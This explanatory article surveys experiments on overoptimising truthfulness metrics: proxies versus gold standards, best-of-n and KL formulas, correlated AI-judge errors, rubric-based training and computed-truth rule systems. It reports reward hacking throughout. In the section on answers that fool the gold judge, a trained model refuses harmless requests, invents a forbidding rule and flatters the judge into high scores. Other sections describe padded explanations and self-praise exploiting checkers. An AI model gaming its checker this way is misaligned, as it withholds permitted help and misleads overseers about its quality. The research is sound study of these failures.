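# Ground-truth labels in experiments on overoptimising truthfulness metrics

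## What a gold standard does in these experiments

Developers use automatic measures of truthfulness to train AI systems and to choose among their answers. Every such measure makes mistakes, so if a developer optimises a system hard enough for a high score, the score can keep rising after the answers have stopped getting truer, and the answers may even get worse. Researchers call this worsening overoptimisation. To detect it, they have to compare the measure with something they trust more.

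Suppose a company trains a system to answer history questions. A checking program labels each answer true or false, and training rewards the answers that pass. After a thousand training steps, the pass rate rises from 70% to 95%. The system may have become more accurate, or it may have learned to use a confident tone and exact dates because the checker tends to pass such answers. The pass rate can't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to check the answers a second way, for instance by having a historian look up a sample in the archives.

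### Proxy, gold standard and pressure

The checker's score is the *proxy*, the score that the developer trains or selects the system to raise. In real experiments, the proxy often comes from a *reward model*, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer, or from an *AI judge*, a language model that grades answers. The historian is the *gold standard*, the source that the experimenters treat as the truth when they check the proxy. Her verdict on a single answer is a *gold label*, and the share of answers she passes is the *gold score*.

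A gold standard is the reference against which other measurements are judged, but it can itself be wrong. This problem has long been familiar in medicine, where doctors assess a new test by comparing it with a reference test. No test is perfect, though people often assume that the reference is "error free", according to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that read dental X-rays, distinguishes whether a reference is independent, whether it is accurate, and whether it measures the right thing. A specialist who reads a CT scan without seeing the X-ray provides an independent reference, yet such scans still miss about a tenth of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

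Experiments with language models have the same gaps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set up the design that much later work copies. They concede that it doesn't account for people sometimes choosing answers that only appear to match what they want. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward "an idealization" and asks experimenters to state what their independent check measures.

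*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the developer has pushed the system towards a high proxy score. The simplest way to measure it is to count training steps. The developer can also apply pressure without training, through *best-of-n*. The system draws n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so pressure grows with n.

A third count, *KL divergence*, measures how far the system's outputs have moved from where they began. Take an answer that the optimised system gives, divide its probability now by its probability under the starting system, and take the natural logarithm; the average of this over the optimised system's answers is the KL divergence, in units called nats. Zero means no change. At six nats the system's answers are, on a geometric average, about 400 times likelier than they were at the start. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the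 formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0 for a single answer, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. (Strictly it is an upper bound, as Wahi notes.) KL divergence is a poor currency for comparing methods, however. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually change the model itself, used up far more of it than best-of-n did, both on the way up and on the way down.

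### Peaks, plateaus and declines

In the usual picture both scores rise at first. The gold score then peaks and falls while the proxy keeps climbing. The amount of pressure at the peak is the *turning point*, and *overoptimisation* in the strict sense is whatever pushing happens beyond it. Here are some invented figures for the history system, with two possible outcomes for the historian's score:

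| Training steps | Checker (proxy) | Historian, if the score declines | Historian, if it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 250 | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| 500 | 86% | 76% | 76% |
| 750 | 91% | 74% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 68% | 76% |

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall using a large reward model as the gold standard. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where increasing n eventually made results worse.

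Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain why the gold score can fall by comparing best-of-n to an auction, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the item most. The answer with the top proxy score may be excellent, or its score may be too high, and a larger pool contains more overrated answers.

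That alone need not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the truth plus independent noise, and the truth and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Then a formula that Gao and colleagues derive implies that the gold score gains, on average, half of what the proxy gains and never turns down. So a widening gap between the scores does not prove overoptimisation. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse in the region the system is moving towards. For example, a reward model might have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

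Not every proxy produces a peak in the gold score. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the gold score changes direction at most once for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The last two columns of the table separate a *decline* from a *plateau*. Researchers call both "divergence", and definitions often don't distinguish them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes overoptimisation as true preference that "saturates or decreases". In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write in their summary that performance can "plateau or degrade", but later define overoptimisation as a regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. The difference matters to a developer because training past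 the start of a plateau wastes money, while training past the start of a decline makes the product worse than a version the developer already had.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, obtained something close to each in one set of experiments, which tested the accuracy of explanations rather than factual truth. A model explains why a rule allowed or blocked a request, and a program computes exactly which features of the request mattered. With one flawed proxy, which could not detect padding, the model cited more and more features and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With another, which checked only the words "allow" or "block", the true score went from 0.731 to 0.714, a drop too small to distinguish from no change given the uncertainty of 0.024. This plateau was also uninteresting, because the proxy score reached its maximum almost at once,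 leaving the model no signal to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a steeper case in a model that answers legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while the gold score, accuracy on 84 held-out questions, fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The gold score was already falling at step 15, so any turning point came earlier. The sample is small, but accuracy also fell in a before-and-after comparison on 320 questions, where the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

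Whether an experiment shows a plateau or a decline can also depend on the choice of gold standard. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) saw almost no drop under best-of-n with one reward model as the gold standard and a clear drop with another.

### Why truthfulness is harder to check than arithmetic

A computer can check a sum by working it out, and it can check code by running it. Running code is a less reliable check than it seems, because Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit in which 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, accepted an incorrect repair. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no equally precise method for checking a long factual answer.

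One difficulty is that facts change. SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, still gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined the time-sensitive questions in five popular question sets. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of these questions had an outdated official answer, depending on the set. The percentages are approximate, because the researchers found the current answers with an automatic search that their own reviewers judged right about 90% of the time.

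Sources also conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) collected 458 questions, many likely to provoke disagreement, and had expert annotators compare the web pages that Google returned for each. For the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, the pages gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. There were 62 conflicts of that kind, which a checker can settle by preferring the newest page. Only 5 came from a source that was simply wrong. Another 115 were conflicts of opinion or of research findings, such as whether fasting benefits people with diabetes or whether humans are fundamentally good. A checker that must print "true" or "false" will print one of them even for these questions, although the evidence has not settled them.

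Answers can also be true but useless. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. It therefore scores informativeness separately. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with long answers while training a model. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A checker that counts true statements would score that answer highly. They note that, at the extreme, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

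### Three kinds of error in a gold standard

Because the historian faces all these difficulties too, her labels will contain errors, and it matters what kind they are.

She might be too strict by a fixed amount, taking five points off every answer. This is a *constant offset*. Wahi works through the same case for a proxy. If the proxy equals the truth plus a constant, its scores are all off by the same amount, but it still ranks the answers in the correct order.

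She might also make *random mistakes*, unrelated to what the answer says. Human labels are noisy enough for this to be a serious problem. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) cite agreement rates of 60–75% between annotators, and they flipped a quarter of their proxies' training labels to imitate this. Real disagreement is probably less random, since people disagree far more about some questions than about others.

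The third kind is *shared error*, a mistake that the proxy and the gold standard both make. Suppose the historian and the people who built the checker relied on the same textbook, which gives the wrong year for a treaty. The historian and the checker will both pass the wrong date and fail the right one. Comparing their verdicts cannot reveal the mistake, because they agree.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses constructed figures to show how much a new test's measured sensitivity can rise when it shares the reference test's misses. Of 100 infected patients, the new test detects 80 and the reference test detects 50. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test detects 40 of the reference's 50, and its measured sensitivity is the correct 80%. If they tend to miss the same patients (a correlation of 0.4), it detects 48 of the 50 and appears to be 96% sensitive,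 although it still detects only 80 of the 100 infected patients.

Language models share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Some of that excess may come from errors in the reference labels, since the official answer is sometimes wrong when three strong judges all reject it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. The evidence is mixed on whether taking the gold standard from a rival company's model would reduce this overlap. The 2025 paper found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading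 models from different companies were about as correlated as models from one company.

Experimenters have taken ground-truth labels from larger AI models, written answer keys, and careful readers of a text that others only skimmed. They have also used rule systems and invented worlds in which a program computes the truth, claim-by-claim checks against sources, and the events that settle a forecast. For contested claims, they have used competent judges who disagree with one another.

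## Another AI model as the gold standard

Human verdicts are expensive, and an experiment on overoptimisation needs many of them because it has to check the system at every level of pressure, and the differences between levels are small. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing human judges with a large reward model that OpenAI had earlier trained on human preferences. They treated its score as the truth and measured everything else against it. Recent experiments with the same design tend to use an AI judge as the gold standard.

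These experiments measure the quality of answers, and truthfulness is only one part of quality. A gold judge may give an accurate answer a lower score for rambling, or fail to penalise a small falsehood in an otherwise useful answer. The experiments can therefore show when quality peaks, but truthfulness could peak earlier, later or not at all.

### The original experiment

The gold model has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A smaller language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to everyday instructions. The gold model scored both answers, and the experimenters marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The experimenters then optimised the answer-writing model against a proxy, by best-of-n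 or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

In this design, the proxy is a smaller model that learns only from the gold model's labels. The experiment treats those labels as correct by definition, including any biases the gold model picked up from its human labellers, and measures how badly the proxy's imitation of the gold model fails under optimisation pressure.

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score since the start. Then

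best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. Roughly, a says how well optimisation pays at first and b says how quickly the payoff wears off.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so its peak is easy to find. Multiplying out gives a·d − b·d², whose slope is a − 2b·d. The slope is zero at

d = a/(2b)

and that is the turning point. The gain there is a²/(4b). The gain is back to nothing at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence.

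The position of the peak is sensitive to b, as some invented values show. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which for best-of-n means about 1,400 candidate answers. If b doubles to 0.4, the peak moves to d = 1.25, or about 1.6 nats, which is only 12 candidates. Because KL divergence grows so slowly with n, a moderately worse proxy can reduce the number of candidates at the peak about a hundredfold.

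The same steps give a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues warn that the reward formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

They chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still fitted. That makes it a real prediction, which is rarer in this literature than one would like. (They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.)

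Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the system being optimised mattered surprisingly little, as the gold score for a 6-billion-parameter version peaked at almost the same KL divergence as for the 1.2-billion one. Penalising the system for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training sooner, though Gao and colleagues suspect this result depends on their training settings.

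The main limitation, already mentioned, is that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. The equivalent for truthfulness is a false answer that sounds authoritative. If such answers deceived the human labellers, the gold model and the proxies all learned to score them highly, and both gold and proxy scores will rise as the system produces more of them.

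Gao and colleagues add that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to real training. They also think their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and caution that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

### A stronger judge checks a cheaper one

Recent experiments often train on a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one particular question, such as "states that the condition is rare after age seven". An AI judge ticks the criteria that an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria ticked. The developer needs a cheap judge because it grades every answer at every training step, but an experimenter can afford to use a better one occasionally.

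Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters this way on medical and science questions. The proxy judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the same answers to questions outside the training set. On the medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell by about three points while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

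When the two judges disagreed, the cheap judge was nearly always the more lenient. At step 600, 41.5% of the medical criteria were passed by the cheap judge but failed by the gold judge, and the reverse happened for 2.5%.

Unlike Gao and colleagues' proxies, GPT-4o-mini was not trained on the gold judge's labels. The two were already 29 points apart on the medical questions before the curves separated, and some of that gap may just be a difference in strictness. Yang and colleagues therefore don't interpret the size of the gap and rely on the change in direction. They argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge would only shift the whole curve up or down by a constant amount, which can't make a rising curve fall.

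That is correct, and it holds for some other errors too. Suppose the gold judge passes a fixed share f of bad answers and fails a fixed share m of good ones, at random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, give a formula which implies that the average verdict is

f + (1 − f − m)·T

where T is the true share of good answers. As long as f and m add up to less than 1, a higher T means a higher gold score. Random mistakes at a constant rate flatten the curve without turning it over.

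The error is "fixed" only if it is the same at every checkpoint, and a judge with constant biases can fail that condition because training changes the answers. For example, a gold judge might take ten points off any answer laid out as a template of headings and bullets, regardless of its content. If 20% of answers look like that at step 240 and 90% at step 600, the average penalty grows from two points to nine, so the gold score drops by seven points even though the answers are no worse.

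Yang and colleagues concede that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the system being trained. A drift of the size imagined above would more than explain the three-point medical decline. The drift would have to be very large to explain the science result, so the science result is better evidence of real damage.

They also looked at the answers, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. On science, all of these late answers hit the length limit. It is hard to imagine a reader preferring them. But the style of the answers had also changed a great deal, and the ratings of a judge sensitive to style would drift as a result. Nearly every setting also had only one training run.

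Their remedy was to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut works every time. At 8 billion parameters, the peak medical score hardly changed (30.9% and 31.5%, against 31.2% with all the criteria), but the later decline was smaller.

Drift can also hide a decline. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of AI checkers that work without a reference answer, in which the share of wrong answers correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as stronger models wrote the answers. If half the answers are truly good throughout and a tenth of the good ones are wrongly failed, the formula gives a gold score that rises from 61% to 86.5% with no improvement in the answers. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, so Gupta and Joshi offer only as a hypothesis that the same drift occurs during training when the checker has a reference answer. An error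 that grows with optimisation pressure would also shift the turning point, even if it didn't create or hide one.

### Three judges, and how many opinions they amount to

A single gold judge may have biases of its own, so one precaution is to use several. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak proxy (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

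Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the proxy had just begun to give credit and measured the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected, which they call the exploitation rate. On medical questions, it rose from 39% to 65% with the weak proxy but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. They use the term *verifier failure* for cases where the proxy gives credit for something the rubric requires but the answer doesn't supply. Often the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one.

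The weak medical run also allowed a comparison between two gold standards. The panel's scores peaked at step 250. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200, as graded by GPT-4.1. The 50-step difference probably means little, since both curves are nearly flat around the top. The HealthBench score was 0.293 at step 200 and 0.291 at step 250, and the panel's score was 0.379 at both steps 250 and 350. Both scores were lower by step 450.

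How good is the panel? Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, which is about as well as human experts agree with one another on similar tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. But the strong proxy, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80 on both, level with the panel. Measured against people, the gold standard was no better than the proxy it was checking. (The answers in this test came from older models, so the comparison is indirect.)

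Requiring unanimity didn't help either. On medicine the three judges together scored 80.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.9.

Correlated errors would explain that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. To work out how much independent evidence the nine judges supplied, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

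effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. Kohli measured r = 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

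The nine judges amounted to only 2.67 votes on sentence pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and to 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, where the labels were fixed in advance. Their shared errors are therefore unlikely to come only from ambiguous sentence pairs, where "wrong" may just mean "different from most people's answer". Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Samples of ten human labels amounted to between four and six votes.

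Hossain and colleagues got a somewhat better figure for ten judges with freely downloadable weights, which together supplied as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes. They also show that treating every judge's vote as independent can overstate the significance of a result. In repeated samples of 100 answer pairs, a test that did this found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

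Choosing judges from different companies gives only weak protection against correlated judgements. The three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all combined models from different companies, and two of those pairs were Claude with Gemini and GPT-4o with Claude. These models are earlier versions of the ones on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. If the newer versions were as closely correlated on medical rubrics, which nobody has measured, the panel of three would amount to about 1.4 independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as conservative because all three judges had to reject a credit, but with 1.4 independent votes this requirement would be only slightly more conservative than using one judge.

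### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel of three judges compare answers from the model trained with the strong proxy on medical questions to those from the original, untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they gave an overall opinion without it.

So a proxy that applies the rubric correctly can still train a model to give worse answers, if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a *rubric-design limitation*, and a better judge does nothing to cure it. The ratings given without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the losses were:

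| Rating | Original model | Trained model | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring truthfulness, and truthfulness and the rubric score moved in opposite directions. The rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, while only 3.6% went to criteria that told the judge to check the answer for errors. A model could therefore gain points by adding material and lose very few when some of it was false. Average answer length nearly tripled, from about 2,100 to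 5,800 characters.

Whether the trained model became less truthful depends on whether one counts its incorrect claims or measures their share of all claims. During training, as an answer to a given question met more of the "presence" criteria, it tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of its claims that were incorrect was essentially uncorrelated with the criteria met (−0.01). A patient who reads the whole answer therefore sees more false claims, although a claim picked at random may be no less reliable than before.

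Even the judges without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That preference is reasonable, but it partly decides in advance whether wider coverage is worth a few more mistakes. The effect was also much milder on HealthBench, where the rubrics penalise more errors. The judges without a rubric preferred the original on 57% of the HealthBench questions where a majority vote produced a clear winner.

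The same three models produced both verdicts, and changing their instructions was enough to reverse the result. The gold standard in an experiment like this is therefore the judge together with its instructions.

### Answers that fool the gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the gold score kept rising when something went wrong. In all the cases described so far, it stopped rising.

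Liu and colleagues stayed close to the 2022 design. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score straight away. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by copying the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then used the smaller judges as proxies to train three language models.

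The proxies that scored without reasoning first gave the familiar result at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters: the proxy score approached its maximum while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies generally delayed the fall. With the reasoning proxies, both scores rose, and the gold score increased slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

The results did not count as overoptimisation under the definition that Gao and colleagues' experiment made standard. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one of the models, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had largely stopped answering. It refused harmless requests, made up a rule that forbade them, and added remarks assuring the judge that the refusal was correct. All 100 of the answers they inspected followed this pattern. The gold judge's instructions called for accuracy and already contained defences against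 tricks of this kind. Liu and colleagues strengthened the defences to target this one, but the trick still worked on the gold judge.

GPT-4.1, another company's model, also rated the refusing model highly. It compares answers in Arena-Hard, a widely used test, and on the creative-writing part the refusing model beat the baseline system 89.6% of the time, ahead of several much larger models.

The proxy had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning and had apparently picked up the same errors, so training a model against the proxy was in effect training it against the gold judge. Liu and colleagues tested this by training reasoning proxies without the gold judge's reasoning, and the usual rise and fall in the gold score returned.

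A developer couldn't have predicted the difference from the proxies' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy that led to the refusals scored 85.9 on agreement, while a 14-billion-parameter proxy without reasoning that led to an ordinary decline scored 87.8.

Gupta and Joshi, who cite both this experiment and Kohli's, conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study they cite, experimenters reversed the reward on 40% of mathematics questions at random, and the trained model's accuracy was 72% instead of 76%. In another, the checker systematically accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random errors do less harm because a system can't learn to cause them, whereas it can learn to write "python" or to congratulate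 itself. Gupta and Joshi list the problem of systems fooling the gold standard itself among the field's open problems.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the difficulty by deliberately adding a flaw to the proxy. The gold standard is an ordinary AI judge, and the proxy is the same judge plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular layout or self-praise. Because the experimenters know exactly how the two scores differ, they can identify when the system starts to exploit the bonus.

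The system exploited the favoured feature in six of eight set-ups, starting between step 68 and step 478. On instruction-following tasks, it exploited the favoured words at step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The more often a feature had accompanied good answers early in training, the sooner the system exploited it. A feature that tends to come with good answers gets rewarded along with them, so it is already common by the time it earns reward on its own.

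The drawback of this control is that the judge's ordinary mistakes appear in both scores and cancel out. Wang and colleagues also tested the finished models on other benchmarks. The model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, against 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compared the answers, it scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge mistakenly rewards the same tricks. To find out how often a judge makes such mistakes, an experimenter needs questions whose answers a program can work out exactly.

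## Rule systems and invented worlds where the truth is computed

Access rules for computer systems supply questions whose true answers can be computed. When an AI agent asks to send an email or open a file, a short program can decide whether to allow it, and anyone with the program can work out exactly why. Arunkumar and colleagues used rules of this kind in their experiments on explanations. Their model receives the rules, the request and the decision, then writes a two- to four-sentence explanation. A confident tone or tidy layout does not affect the true score.

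### Scoring an explanation exactly

Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role, the type of login, whether the message contains a password, and the number of past violations. Together they allow 124,416 different requests. The rules form an ordered list, and the first rule that matches a request determines the decision. The program runs every possible request through the list and stores the decisions in a table.

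A set of features is a *sufficient reason* for a decision if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. It is *minimal* if dropping any one feature would break the guarantee. To find every minimal sufficient reason, the program goes through the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, starting with the smallest. For each subset, it checks whether all the requests in the table that share the current request's values on those features got the same decision. Once a subset passes, the program skips every larger subset that contains it.

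Suppose the only rule blocks messages that contain a password and go to an outside address, and an intern emails a password to a public website. The one minimal sufficient reason consists of two features, the password and the outside address. A padded explanation might cite both of them but add that the sender is an intern, has two past violations, used the email tool and logged in with a weak method. That makes six cited features, of which two matter:

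precision = 2/6 = 0.33

recall = 2/2 = 1

true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is how much of a complete reason the explanation covers. An explanation that cited only the password and the address would score 1. If a decision has several minimal reasons, covering any one gives full recall, and citing features from the others doesn't lower precision. Explanations also lose points for excessive length or for naming the wrong decision.

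In one part of this process, a program matches phrases in the explanation to list the features cited there, rather than computing anything from the rules. Arunkumar and colleagues checked the program against a language model but not against human readers.

### Training against flawed checkers

They then built seven kinds of checker, each with a deliberate defect, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each one for 150 steps. The flawed checker set the rewards, while the program logged the true score of every answer. The final test used 96 requests under rules the model had not seen in training.

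For comparison, they also trained the model on the true score itself, which raised that score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Most experiments on overoptimisation lack this control because it requires a gold standard that is practical to apply to every training answer.

A checker's *selection error* is the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, it rates the worse one higher. A tie counts as half an error. Selection error is 0 for a perfect checker and 0.5 for one that chooses at random. Measuring it doesn't require a trained model, because the test explanations come from templates. Some are accurate, some partial and some padded.

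| Checker used in training | Defect | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features as cited or not cited | 0.080 | 0.821 |
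| Noise, 15% | The same, at 15% | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, at 30% | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Works from a list with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| AI judge | A language model lists the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Two scores in a cell are two runs, and every run started from 0.731.

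The sufficiency checker gives the padded explanation in the example full marks, because adding features to a set that already guarantees a decision can't undo the guarantee. Citing nearly every feature is therefore the safest way to score high, and training moved the model in that direction. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. At the end of the first run, the proxy score on the test requests was 0.940, which was 0.273 above the true score. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered, and had a proxy score of 1.00 and a true score of 0.55.

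The explanations also became slightly shorter, so a developer checking only for growing length would have missed the problem. Recall, like sufficiency, does not penalise padding, and the recall-only checker led to the same padding, with a final proxy score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

The apparent damage depends on the baseline. In the first sufficiency run, the true score ended 0.064 below its starting point but 0.204 below the average of the models trained on the exact score. Most of the 0.204 gap was missed improvement, which an experimenter could not have seen without those models as a control.

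Outcome-only training ran out of signal partly because the training method takes eight answers to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Nearly every explanation contained the right decision word, so the eight answers usually got the same score.

Noise did more harm than the result with random errors in mathematics rewards might suggest. Error rates of 15% or more left the model worse than before training. One likely reason is that the errors apply to each feature separately. With ten features and a 15% error rate, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, so most rewards contained a mistake. The noisy checker also scored the model below its true score.

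The stability of the training method also matters. Under an earlier, less stable set-up, the true score of the 15% run fell to 0.083. Under the same set-up, one run trained on the exact score also fell, to 0.401, so noise was not the only cause.

Outdated rules did little harm, even though deleting a single rule changed up to 10% of the 124,416 decisions in one rule list. The missing rule made many scores too low but mostly left explanations in the right order, and this training method uses almost nothing except the order.

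The AI judge also did no measurable harm in its one run. It had a much narrower job than judges who grade whole answers, because it only had to list the features an explanation cited. The program still worked out which of them mattered.

### What replicated

In these runs, the shortfall against exact-score training roughly followed a formula:

damage = β × selection error × share of training steps with a usable signal

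The fitted value of β was 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. Arunkumar and colleagues think overrating is worse because it rewards a particular bad habit that the model can learn, while underrating mostly wastes good answers.

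They fitted the formula after seeing the results, so it needed a fresh test. They rewrote the training code for different software and hardware, added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, and wrote down predictions in advance. Training on the sufficiency checker did damage and increased padding in all ten new settings, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The sufficiency checker also did more damage than outdated rules wherever they compared the two. For the same amount of selection error, overrating again did more damage than underrating, 3.2 times as much, but the uncertainty range is 1.0 to 10.5.

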